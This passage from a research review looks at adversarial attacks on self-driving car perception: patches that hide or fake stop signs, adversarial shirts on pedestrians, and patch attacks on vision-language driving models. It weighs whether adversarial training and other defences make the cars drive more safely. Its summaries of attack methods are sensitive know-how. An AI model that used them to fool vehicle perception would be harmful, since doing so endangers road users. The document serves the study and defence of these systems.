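The individual scores are unreliable, however, because each seems to come from a single run on a single route. Interfuser sometimes scored 100 under interference, higher than with clean images, and Transfuser scored higher with strong interference in every fourth frame than with weak interference in every 11th. The large drops under continuous blur are convincing, but a difference of 20 or 30 points elsewhere in the table could be chance.

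### Two pedestrians and a phantom stop sign

An attack also has to last long enough to change the car's behaviour. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians in CARLA wore shirts printed with a red camellia, altered so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. The attack creates a false sign instead of hiding a real one. When there were two pedestrians, each wore half of the picture, and one stood slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the car's camera.

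The car never stopped when there was only one pedestrian or when two pedestrians stood still. When two pedestrians walked alongside the car at about the same speed, it stopped completely in 5 of 10 runs. Their walking kept the pattern in view for longer, and the car often slowed down before reaching the junction.

The adversarial pattern itself may have contributed little. An unaltered picture of the flower, again split over two moving pedestrians, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and ordinary shirts stopped it in 1 of 10. The agent also reported an average of six stop-sign detections per run at the junction when there were no pedestrians, although the researchers had removed the real sign. The agent seems biased toward detecting a stop sign there, which would make it easier to fool with a false sign and perhaps less vulnerable to attacks that hide a real one.

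Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also checked 27 available CARLA agents and found that only one, Simlingo, stopped correctly at stop signs. Simlingo uses a language model to interpret the camera images. They suspect that the other agents learned to give stop signs low priority because the competition's penalty for running one is small, a factor of 0.8. Researchers testing stop-sign attacks in CARLA therefore have to check first that the agent stops for an unaltered sign. If it doesn't, hiding the sign won't change how the agent drives, and neither will a defence that restores the detection.

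### Commercial cars and remembered signs

In tests published in 2024, Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks on commercial cars rather than in simulation. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two were both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and they succeeded in all three runs. That car recognised attacked speed-limit signs every time. In the original papers, the same three attack methods had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred to other networks, compared with 6.7% in the car tests.

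To test how long the cars kept a sign in memory, the researchers parked each car, displayed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds, while the fourth had lost it after 20.

Memory of this kind makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. If the car has five chances to detect and store a sign, and an attack works half the time at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to earlier hiding attacks, the success rates of some fell from the published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

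However, memory doesn't explain the results in the four cars. The car that forgot the sign resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car they fooled was one that remembered signs for a minute. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that patterns built on public detectors did not transfer to the cars' own networks. Memory would then be a further obstacle for attacks that transfer but work only part of the time.

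The low test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to the sign and, at 20 frames per second, gets nearly 450 chances to detect it. At 30 mph it would get about 75. An attack that fails at 5 mph might therefore succeed at normal speed, particularly against a car that needs to detect the sign only once.

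### Harder braking and a side camera

Better braking can compensate for a weaker detector, because a late detection matters only if the car can no longer stop in time. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in CARLA with a car travelling at 85 km/h (53 mph). They marked the simulated stop sign with patterns inspired by published attacks and used the one that lowered the detector's confidence most. The basic car braked with constant force once it detected the sign.

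Their first defence adjusts the braking force to the distance. It estimates the distance from the height of the sign's box in the image and calculates the deceleration that the car needs to stop there. At 85 km/h and 38 metres, this is 7.3 m/s², or about three quarters of full braking. The other defence adds a side camera and brakes fully as soon as that camera detects the sign. The published coordinates give these stopping positions along the road:

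| Test | Where the car stopped |
|---|---|
| Unaltered sign, basic braking | 4.3 m before the sign |
| Altered sign, basic braking | 10.3 m past the sign |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | 7.0 m before the sign |
| Altered sign, side camera | 3.0 m before the sign |

Adjusting the braking moved the stopping point by more than 17 metres without any change to the detector. The altered pattern had only delayed detection, and the basic car failed because it did not brake harder when it had less room. Harder braking could not prevent the violation if an attack kept the sign hidden until the car was inside its minimum braking distance, about 28 metres at this speed.

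The side camera helped because it detected the altered sign early enough. Romano Martinez and colleagues had not optimized the pattern against their own detector or against two cameras at once. The altered cone that fooled both camera and lidar shows that an attacker can sometimes design an object to fool a second sensor as well.

With both defences switched on, the car also stopped for altered signs in other simulated towns and at different distances from the road. It began braking 35 to 38 metres from the sign in most of these tests, but in one it began at 25.6 metres and took 2.55 seconds to stop. A steady stop from 85 km/h in that time would cover 30 metres, so the car must have been going more slowly or have stopped past the sign. The study did not include an adversarially trained detector, so its results don't show whether earlier detection would work better than harder braking, or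 whether a car would benefit from both.

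## Driving tests of adversarially trained networks

A few researchers have let an adversarially trained network control a robot or a simulated car and counted its failures. Most of these networks output the steering or the path directly, instead of passing bounding boxes to a tracker and planner. Their results still show how a loss of clean accuracy can lead to crashes, and under which conditions.

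### Three kinds of error

Accuracy figures don't show how errors are distributed. A robot that misreads one frame in twenty at random behaves very differently from one that misreads every frame in a particular corridor, although both may be right 95% of the time. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, therefore defined three kinds of error, using a threshold η above which the loss counts as too high:

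- A transient error affects one input, while the loss stays below η for all other inputs within a small distance. A steering network that jerks the wheel in a single frame makes a transient error.
- A systematic error affects every input. An example is a network that always steers too far to the left.
- A conditional error affects one group of inputs. The average loss is above η within the group and below η everywhere else, as with a network that fails only when the sun is low.

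Almost any network makes conditional errors by this definition, because its accuracy is bound to be uneven. What matters is whether adversarial training adds new ones. To study this, Lechner and colleagues generalized adversarial training to what they call safety-domain training:

min over θ of [ (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σⱼ max over x̃ in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x̃)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, each Dⱼ is a region of possible inputs, zⱼ is the output required throughout that region, and λ sets how much the worst case counts. If each region contains all images within ε of a training image, the second term is ordinary adversarial training. A region can also be "all lidar scans with an object less than 20 centimetres ahead", where any output except "forward" is correct. Training is meant to continue until the worst loss in every region is at most δ.

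The theorem states that the expected loss inside the regions is then no higher than the expected loss outside them:

E[ L | x in some Dⱼ ] ≤ E[ L | x in no Dⱼ ]

In the proof, no loss inside the regions can exceed δ, because training continued until that was true. The expected loss outside the regions is at least the ordinary training loss, which is assumed to be at least δ.

That last step needs a stronger assumption. Lechner and colleagues assume that the total training loss, including the worst-case term, is at least δ, but the proof needs the ordinary term alone to be at least δ. Suppose δ is 0.1, λ is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the average worst-case loss is 0.08. The total of 0.13 satisfies their assumption, yet the loss could be higher inside the safety regions (0.08) than outside them (0.05). The proof works with the stronger assumption, but the theorem then shows little more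 than that a network which fits its safety regions better than its ordinary examples will do better inside those regions. The theorem also compares two groups of inputs for the same network, not an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, so it can't show that adversarial training made anything worse.

Lechner and colleagues make a second argument for that claim. If training on one input affects only nearby inputs, any new errors should appear just outside the safety regions. (The printed inequality puts these errors at least a certain distance away, but the argument implies at most that distance, so the inequality looks like a slip.) This is plausible, since a robot that has learned never to drive forward when an object is 20 centimetres away may also refuse when it is 30 centimetres away.

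### A robot that follows its operator

The tests used a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognised the operator's gestures in camera images and switched the robot on or off. Another used lidar scans to select one of seven movement commands.

The gesture network went through adversarial training with FGSM at budgets of 1 and 2. The following network went through safety-domain training at three levels of strictness, using a method that guarantees the worst-case loss instead of estimating it. At level 1, the network must not choose "forward" if at least three neighbouring laser beams measure less than 20 centimetres. At level 2, a single beam is enough, and level 3 covers a wider range of surroundings. Each network then controlled the robot in seven scenarios:

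| Network and training | Clean validation accuracy | Result over seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Following, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Following, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Following, level 3 | 53.2% | None completed |

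Nobody attacked the robot during these runs, so they measure only how much the training reduced driving safety. The training also had a benefit, since an attack could make the ordinary following network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead but could not make the other three networks do so.

The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, in scenarios such as a narrow hallway and a path around boxes. These failures fit the prediction that errors appear near the edge of the forbidden region, but the theorem probably doesn't explain them. The proof applies only if the ordinary training loss is at least δ, and the level 1 network's loss was probably very small, since it was right on 99.7% of its training scans. Overfitting to only 2,705 scans would be a simpler explanation for the drop to 76.8% on new scans.

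The gesture errors at ε = 2 were spread over all seven scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient. If the robot had to see the same gesture in several frames before reacting, it would ignore many of these errors, much as a tracker ignores brief missed detections.

The training method may have caused most of the damage at ε = 2. Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of a network that had learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the earlier layers stayed as easy to attack as before. Under attack, the network classified only 32.5% of its training images correctly, less than the roughly 45% it would have scored by always answering "idle".

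A follow-up study supports this explanation. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, retrained all the layers of several networks on the same gestures, starting from a stronger set of pre-trained weights. They also photographed new gestures at another time and place. These are the accuracies on unattacked images for a convolutional network, ResNet50, and for the largest vision transformer they tried:

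| Training budget ε | ResNet50, original place | ResNet50, new place | Transformer, original place | Transformer, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 93.5% | 98.7% | 85.9% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 86.1% | 99.3% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 76.0% | 99.5% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 96.8% | 68.6% | 98.6% | 71.0% |
| 8 | 70.3% | 51.8% | 64.6% | 47.2% |

At ε = 2, ResNet50 lost less than a point of accuracy in the original place, and it was right on 96.0% of images under an attack of the same size. In the new place it lost 17.5 points. Testing only on images from the original place would have suggested that the robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy. The large transformer lost no accuracy in either place at ε = 1 or ε = 2, so the loss depends on the network.

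### 400 simulated drives per network

The same study measures most directly how adversarial training affects ordinary driving. The network receives a 160 × 48 pixel camera image and predicts the curvature of the road ahead. It learned from recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues then let it steer in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator built on recorded drives. They counted a run as a crash if the car left the road.

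They tested several remedies that other researchers had proposed for the loss of clean accuracy. One network had 7.7 million parameters instead of 440,000, because theory suggests that robustness requires a larger network. Another was a vision transformer with 2 million parameters. A third used SiLU, a smoother function inside each artificial neuron, and a fourth used stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small. A later version of the paper raises the number of trained networks from 435 to 456 and adds a fifth remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training.

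Each network drove 100 times in each of four conditions. The training data included no autumn or night drives. The table gives the number of crashes per 100 runs, again with no attack during the drives:

| Condition | Network | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Summer | Larger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Summer | Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
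| Winter | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
| Winter | Larger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Winter | Transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Autumn | Baseline | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Autumn | Larger | 1 | 14 | 42 | 67 | 86 |
| Autumn | Transformer | 0 | 43 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
| Night | Baseline | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
| Night | Larger | 52 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Night | Transformer | 68 | 69 | 80 | 81 | 64 |

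At ε = 2, the larger network completed all 200 summer and winter drives but left the road in 42 of 100 autumn drives. The same design with ordinary training crashed once in autumn. The adversarially trained network's error depended on the season, so tests in familiar seasons would not have revealed it.

No adversarially trained network drove safely in either unfamiliar condition, autumn or night. Across all the designs and budgets in the crash tables, the fewest crashes were 14 in autumn and 60 at night. The autumn result is much stronger evidence against adversarial training than the night result, because the ordinary networks also crashed in 36 to 71 of their 100 night drives. They had never learned to drive in the dark, so the night runs provide little evidence of how much adversarial training worsens the driving of a network that has learned to.

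Two of the remedies, the larger network and the transformer, reduced crashes in familiar seasons. In winter at ε = 5, the baseline crashed 35 times, the larger network 5 times and the transformer twice. Stronger weight decay helped only at low values of ε. The smoother function made driving much worse, although earlier work on image classification had recommended it. In summer at ε = 8, the network with this function crashed 77 times, compared with 12 for the baseline. None of the remedies prevented the autumn crashes.

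The exact counts are less certain than 100 runs suggest. The gesture and following experiments account for 390 of the 435 networks, which leaves 45 for driving, one for each combination of the five designs and nine budgets. All 100 runs in a cell therefore share any peculiarities of a single training run. For example, the transformer's night crashes fell from 91 at ε = 7 to 64 at ε = 8, and the change in budget is unlikely to be the reason. But chance can't explain the rise in autumn, which appears in all five designs as soon as ε reaches 1.

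Lechner and colleagues conclude that the side effects of adversarial training outweigh the improvements by an order of magnitude. These improvements are the few points of accuracy and robustness gained from the remedies. The team did not drive the networks under attack, so the study doesn't compare the crashes that adversarial training causes with those it prevents. If an attack with ε = 2 made the ordinary network leave the road every time, an operator who expected many attacks might still choose the hardened one, at least for summer driving.

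The autumn result also seems to conflict with Det-AdvProp's gains on corrupted photographs at ε = 1, possibly because the steering networks were trained only on attacked images, while Det-AdvProp also uses clean ones. Nobody has repeated the autumn test with a network trained on both.

### Noise inside UniAD and VAD

UniAD and VAD are much closer to a complete driving system. Both take images from several cameras and produce a planned path, using modules that detect objects, map the road and predict how other vehicles will move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed a method for adversarially training such networks in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024). They wrote that nobody had applied adversarial training to end-to-end driving models before. This is true of networks with several modules, but steering networks had already been adversarially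 trained in 2022.

The modules make the inner step of the min-max objective harder to define, as the separate losses of a detector do. Noise that spoils the road map may hardly affect the path, and a planner that has only ever received good maps may fail when it gets a slightly bad one. The method deals with this in two ways:

1. It adds adversarial noise in front of each module, and not only to the camera images. The noise is chosen to raise the loss of the whole network, so it targets errors that matter to the other modules too.
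2. It adjusts the weight of each module's loss during training, depending on how much that loss has fallen so far. This is meant to stop one module from improving at the expense of the rest.

On nuScenes recordings, the usual measure is the planning error, the average distance between the planned positions and where the human driver went. In tests without an attack, adversarial training raised UniAD's error from 1.08 to 1.28 metres (19%) and VAD's from 0.73 to 1.08 metres (48%). It's hard to say what this means for safety, because a plan that brakes a little earlier than the human did also counts as an error, while a few paths that lead off the road could go unnoticed in the average.

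VAD's figures are also odd. After adversarial training, its planning error was 1.08 metres on clean images but 0.89 metres under several of the attacks, though an attack should not improve a plan. The network may have adapted so closely to attacked images that it plans less well from clean ones, which would be a warning for ordinary driving, or the table may contain a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks in closed loop in CARLA and report that the defended versions drove better under attack and under natural image corruption. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the defended VAD's score is 26.87 in the text but 35.39, almost a third higher, in the table. The table also lists 27.41 in two columns for the defended UniAD, which could be a copying error.

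The CARLA table also has no results for the hardened networks without an attack. Their higher planning error on recorded drives suggests that they would drive somewhat worse in closed loop, but the difference could be close to zero or very large. In the autumn drives, a budget of 1 was enough to raise one network's crashes from 1 to 30.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

The nearest successor is Dinashi's master's thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (2026), which studied a simulated car in CARLA with two networks. One marks the lane in the camera image, and the other uses the image and the marked lane to choose a steering angle. FGSM and PGD attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger perturbations to do comparable harm. Dinashi then trained only the steering network adversarially,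 which made the car consistently safer under attack.

This is evidence that hardening one module can improve what a car does. However, the module that mattered was the one that steers, and the perception network was less vulnerable. The University of Waterloo has placed the thesis under a two-year embargo, and the public summary doesn't cover how the hardened car drove when it wasn't under attack.

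*Securing the Lane* (2025) reports that adversarial training protected lane detectors against patches in the simulator MetaDrive without reducing their accuracy. Gaussian noise also worked as a defence. Since noise is usually a weak defence, these patches may not have been a hard test. The paper reports accuracy and attack success, but not crashes.

Adversarial training has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where a driving policy learns by trial and error. Researchers train a second network as the adversary instead of altering images with PGD, and the two networks improve in turn. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) does this for a left turn across traffic in the simulator SUMO. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists stable performance without an attack among the properties such a method should have, which shows that worse performance without an attack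 is a known problem there too.

*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary that tampers with steering commands during lane changes. Adversarial training helped somewhat, but the trained policies overfitted and depended on having seen the attack before. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary controller for normal driving and added an adversarially trained correction that switches on only when the car's motion looks abnormal. Under attack, this reduced deviation from the planned path by up to 78%.

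The same arrangement could preserve a detector's clean accuracy. A check on the car's motion is harder to fool by changing pixels than RobustDet's discriminator was, but it can react only after the motion has changed. It would miss an attack that hides a stop sign if the car drives smoothly past the sign.

Newer planners still need protection. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four models that generate several candidate paths and then score them to choose one. With ε = 8, its attack pushed the scoring step towards unsafe paths, lowering the models' driving scores by 40% to 80% and causing collisions in 26% to 51% of cases. An earlier attack with the same budget and PGD procedure but a different objective lowered the scores by only 16% to 34%. A planner hardened against one objective could therefore still fail against another.

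Those scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that falls between recorded data and a closed-loop test. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, the model plans once, a controller follows the path for four simulated seconds, and the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score is

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a serious failure in either can reduce the whole score to zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. As with replayed recordings, errors cannot build up from one plan to the next.

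Many recent driving models build on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training impractical for these models because it takes too much computation and reduces performance on clean images. Their alternative classifies each image as clean, patched or altered throughout. It then masks patches in grey or, if the whole image was altered, adds corrective text to the model's instructions. This improved the overall score by 4.89% on Dolphins, a set of questions about driving scenes. Dolphins grades only the model's answers, so a higher score need not mean better driving.

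Training only the part of the model that processes images would take less compute. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tried this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. In simulated tasks, an adversarial patch increased the average failure rate by about 75% compared with no patch, and by 53% compared with a patch of random noise. Adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder made the model substantially more resistant. Carmakers could apply the same method to a driving model, but tests on a robot arm don't show how that model would handle a junction.

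Training on ordinary image corruptions takes little compute compared with adversarial training, and it doesn't seem to harm these models. The best model in *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), which was trained on corrupted images, scored 91.27 on clean NAVSIM scenes and an average of 90.78 under five kinds of corruption, such as blur. Its clean score was the highest of all the models compared. These results don't imply that the model can resist an attacker who can compute gradients.

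Closed-loop tests of attacks on end-to-end models remain rare, as *AD²* pointed out in 2026, and tests of hardened models are even rarer. Wong and colleagues recommend a standard leaderboard for attacks on CARLA agents. If it also tested every defended agent without an attack, it would show how well each one drives under normal conditions, which is missing from the UniAD and VAD results.

### From steering networks to detectors

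The crash counts above can't be converted into crash counts for a car with a hardened detector. In the 2022 tests, the network's output controlled the steering directly. A constant curvature error of 0.002 per metre, equivalent to mistaking a straight road for a very gentle bend, moves a car 0.9 metres sideways over 30 metres unless later frames correct it. A car with a separate detector is less sensitive to small errors, because it still stops when a bounding box is slightly misplaced, and its tracker can fill in brief gaps when the detector misses an object.

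A road-following test would also never reveal some detector failures. The edges of the road are always present and fill much of the camera image, but a pedestrian 60 metres away would be only two to four pixels tall in the steering networks' 160-pixel-wide images, assuming a lens that covers 60 to 90 degrees. Following the road didn't require detecting such a person, so the networks' crash counts don't reflect the drop in performance on small, distant objects found in the detector benchmarks.

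The attacks also differ. Lechner, Zhang and Dinashi all trained their networks to resist small changes spread over the whole input and designed to alter the steering or the path. Success against these changes in CARLA doesn't predict success against a sticker on a stop sign, because pixel-level training gave inconsistent protection in the patch tests.

UniAD comes closest to the missing case because it contains a module that detects objects and tracks them over time. But the adversarial training added noise before every module at once. If the hardened network drives better under attack, its detection module may be missing fewer objects, or its planner may handle detection errors better. To separate the two effects, researchers could harden only the detection module, use an attack to hide a single pedestrian, and compare how the car drives with this network and with the original.

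The autumn crashes seem the most likely of these results to also occur with object detectors, because they suggest the network relied on image features that stopped working when the scenery changed. This is a guess, but testing it would require only an ordinary detector, an adversarially trained one, and footage from a season missing from both detectors' training data.

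## Has the effect on a full driving system been measured?

The effect has apparently not been measured. Four searches of the preprint archive arXiv, which returned papers from 2025 and 2026, found no study that tested an adversarially trained object detector against an evasion attack in closed-loop driving. Such a test may exist, because the searches did not trace the papers that cite Wang and colleagues or cover other archives, company reports or the news.

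Wang and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2023 and recommended measuring how existing defences, such as adversarial training, change the outcome of attacks on the whole vehicle before designing new defences. They left this to future work. Wang's 2024 dissertation lists no such test in its table of contents or list of figures. It lists a check of whether retraining on augmented data weakens an attack on a camera and lidar together, but presents this as a defence of the networks rather than a driving test.

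### The closest match

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, had all the parts needed to measure this effect but did not combine them. AdROD defends object detectors without adversarial training. It generates up to ten slightly different copies of the detector for each frame and gives each copy a differently scrambled version of the image, so a patch that hides a stop sign from one copy is less likely to hide it from all of them. One version, AdROD-I, runs all the time, while AdROD-II switches on only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears.

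For comparison, Wu and colleagues also adversarially trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people. The first five rows below show how often an attack succeeded, by hiding the object, changing its label or badly misplacing its box:

| Test | Ordinary detector | Trained on patched stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop signs, FTE | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
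| Stop signs, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| People, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Cars, freely placed patch | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |
| Clean mAP on COCO (IoU 0.5) | 56.2 | 53.9 | 54.1 |

Adversarial training protected stop signs slightly better than AdROD-I did, at almost the same clean accuracy. It did not protect people, since the square patch worked better against the trained detector than against the ordinary one. At the threshold used in the test, training lowered clean precision by 3.2 points and recall by 1.2, averaged over all classes. In a car, that might mean more needless braking and more missed objects.

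The patches in the table were optimized against the ordinary detector, so the adversarially trained one faced only transfer attacks. Wu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against AdROD-I, and the most effective one raised the attack success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. The adversarially trained detector might have done much worse in an equivalent test.

The driving test used OpenCDA, driving software linked to the CARLA simulator. The car begins to stop once the detector has found the stop sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, both with the ordinary detector and with AdROD. With a SysAdv patch on the sign, the car missed more stops as speed increased when it used the ordinary detector. With either version of AdROD, it missed no stops at up to 35 km/h, and at 40 km/h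 it missed stops only with AdROD-II, and only occasionally.

Wu and colleagues report these driving results for the ordinary detector and AdROD, but not for the adversarially trained detectors. Their success rates on individual images suggest that the detector trained on stop signs would also have prevented most of the missed stops. But the test was probably too easy to reveal a loss in ordinary driving, because its top speed was about 25 mph, the lowest speed in the 2023 study, and the ordinary detector never failed without an attack.

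An outdoor trial with a printed patch did include the adversarially trained detectors, but again no car reacted to their output. The detector trained on stop signs performed about as well as AdROD, and the one trained on people did much worse. However, the patch had no effect on the ordinary detector between 20 and 12 metres. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop, so even an undefended car would probably have started to brake before the patch took effect.

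### What the other studies tested

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested detection and driving separately. They put adversarial patches and textures on a car in CARLA and measured only whether YOLO detected it. Their driving tests used another vehicle that had learned to cause crashes, for example by cutting in. That vehicle raised the collision rate of CARLA's built-in autopilot from 1% to 17% on one map and from 0% to 21% on another. Neither set of tests included an adversarially trained detector.

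The table below compares the main studies. Where a study trained a network adversarially, the last column refers to that network.

| Study | Adversarially trained detector? | Object-evasion attack? | Closed loop? | Results without an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, stop signs | No | Yes | Yes | Driving |
| Wu and colleagues, detector tests | Yes | Yes | No | Images |
| Wu and colleagues, driving tests | No | Yes | Yes | Driving |
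| PBCAT | Yes | Yes | No | Images |
| Chen and colleagues, stop signs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lechner and colleagues, simulated drives | No, a steering network | No attack | Yes | Driving |
| Zhang and colleagues, UniAD and VAD | Only as part of a whole driving network | No, noise in every module | Yes | Recorded drives |
| Dinashi | No, a steering network | No | Yes | Not in the public summary |
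| Romano Martinez and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Driving |
| Sahu and colleagues | No | No, mostly blur, interference and ghost objects | Yes | Driving |
| Li and colleagues, driving tests | No | No, a hostile vehicle | Yes | Driving |

No row has a plain "yes" in all of the first three columns. The detector studies evaluate only the predicted bounding boxes, and the driving studies either leave the detector undefended, defend it by means other than adversarial training, or harden a different kind of network.

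### When adversarial training would pay

Suppose a is the share of stop signs on a car's routes that someone has attacked. Let Δv be the amount by which adversarial training lowers the chance of running an attacked sign, and Δc the amount by which it raises the chance of running an ordinary one. If every violation does the same harm, training pays when

a · Δv > (1 − a) · Δc

which is the same as a > Δc / (Δv + Δc). As an illustration, take Δv = 0.7 and Δc = 0.00001. Training then prevents 7 violations in every 10 encounters with an attacked sign and causes one in every 100,000 encounters with an ordinary sign. It breaks even when about 1 sign in 70,000 is attacked.

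Neither number is a measurement. The value of 0.7 is roughly how much the redesigned attacks raised the violation rate in the 2023 simulations, so using it assumes that training would undo almost all of that increase. Δv could be close to zero if the tracker already compensates for an attack, or if an adaptive attack also works against the trained detector.

The loss of safety in ordinary driving could be far greater than 0.00001. In the 2023 footage, YOLO v5 detected an unaltered sign in 98.7% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, 89.4% between 25 and 30, and 52.3% between 30 and 35. At 35 mph, the car has to start braking 20 metres from the sign and gets about six frames in each 5-metre stretch. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and misses are independent, it fails to start tracking the sign in time in about 0.1% of approaches.

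If adversarial training shortened the detector's range by 5 metres, the three rates would become 89.4%, 52.3% and 25.3%, and by the same calculation the tracker would fail in about 14% of approaches. Nobody has measured such a shift. But with the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a 75-centimetre sign counts as small beyond about 23 metres, and robust detectors lost the largest share of their clean accuracy on small objects.

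| Δv (violations avoided per attacked sign) | Δc (violations added per ordinary sign) | Training breaks even when attackers target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00001 | 1 sign in 70,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.001 | 1 sign in 700 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 1 sign in 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 1 sign in 5,000 |

The third row assumes a 5-metre loss of range, and no plausible number of attacks would justify that loss. If training instead made ordinary driving slightly safer, as training with random roof objects might, Δc would be negative and training would be worthwhile even without any attacks.

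The comparison also depends on assuming that every event does equal harm. An attacker can choose a busy junction, where a violation is more likely to kill someone, which favours adversarial training. Needless hard braking counts against adversarial training, although one such event usually does less harm than running a stop sign. A full comparison would have to weight each kind of event by its expected harm.

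### Why small tests can't settle it

Most of the driving tests used very few runs. Wang and colleagues did 10 for each combination of attack, detector and speed, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues (2026) did 10 for each arrangement of pedestrians. A car with a true violation rate of 26% would still complete 10 runs without a violation about 5% of the time, so 10 such runs can't rule out a rate as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

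For larger tests, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs:

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | A test with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Stop signs in the 2023 study |
| 20 | 14% | ControlLoc, the attack that misplaces a vehicle's box |
| 100 | 3% | The ordinary traffic cone in Wang's dissertation |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | None found |

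Small tests are much better at detecting a large benefit than a small harm. If an ordinary detector led to 7 violations in 10 attacked runs and a hardened one led to none, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 0.3% of the time. But if the hardened detector also caused one extra violation in every 1,000 ordinary encounters, 10 runs without an attack would almost certainly not reveal it. A series of small studies could therefore make adversarial training look beneficial, with no downside, even if it did more harm than good on real roads.

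Even 300,000 runs without a failure would only put an upper limit on one detector's failure rate. If a hardened detector fails twice in 100,000 encounters and an ordinary one fails once, it would take about 2.4 million runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

This would take a lot of simulator time, but it is possible. The openpilot simulations in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* each covered 100 seconds of driving. 300,000 runs of that length would be about 347 days of driving, or three and a half days on 100 simulators running in real time. Comparing the two detectors would take about eight weeks. Runs that cover only the approach to a single sign would be shorter. Giving both detectors the same routes, traffic and weather would also reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation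 would cancel out.

### Braking as a measure

Collisions are rare even in difficult simulated traffic, so a test should also count braking errors, which are more frequent. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, used three suitable measures in CARLA:

- A missed braking episode is an unbroken period in which the car needs to brake for an object but never does.
- A needless hard-braking event starts when the car brakes hard although the true scene doesn't require it.
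- A preventable collision is counted once per drive, as the share of drives in which one occurs.

Their controller brakes according to the deceleration the car would need to stop short of each object in its path. It slows the car if the required deceleration is at least 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s².

Pham and colleagues were not studying attacks. They wanted to save computation by examining only the important parts of a camera image at high resolution. Their program places imaginary objects at different points on the road and checks whether the planner would act differently. If it would, the detector examines that part of the image more closely. The results come from 155 routes, each driven three times:

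| Image given to the detector | Missed braking episodes per drive | Needless hard-braking events per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image, 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
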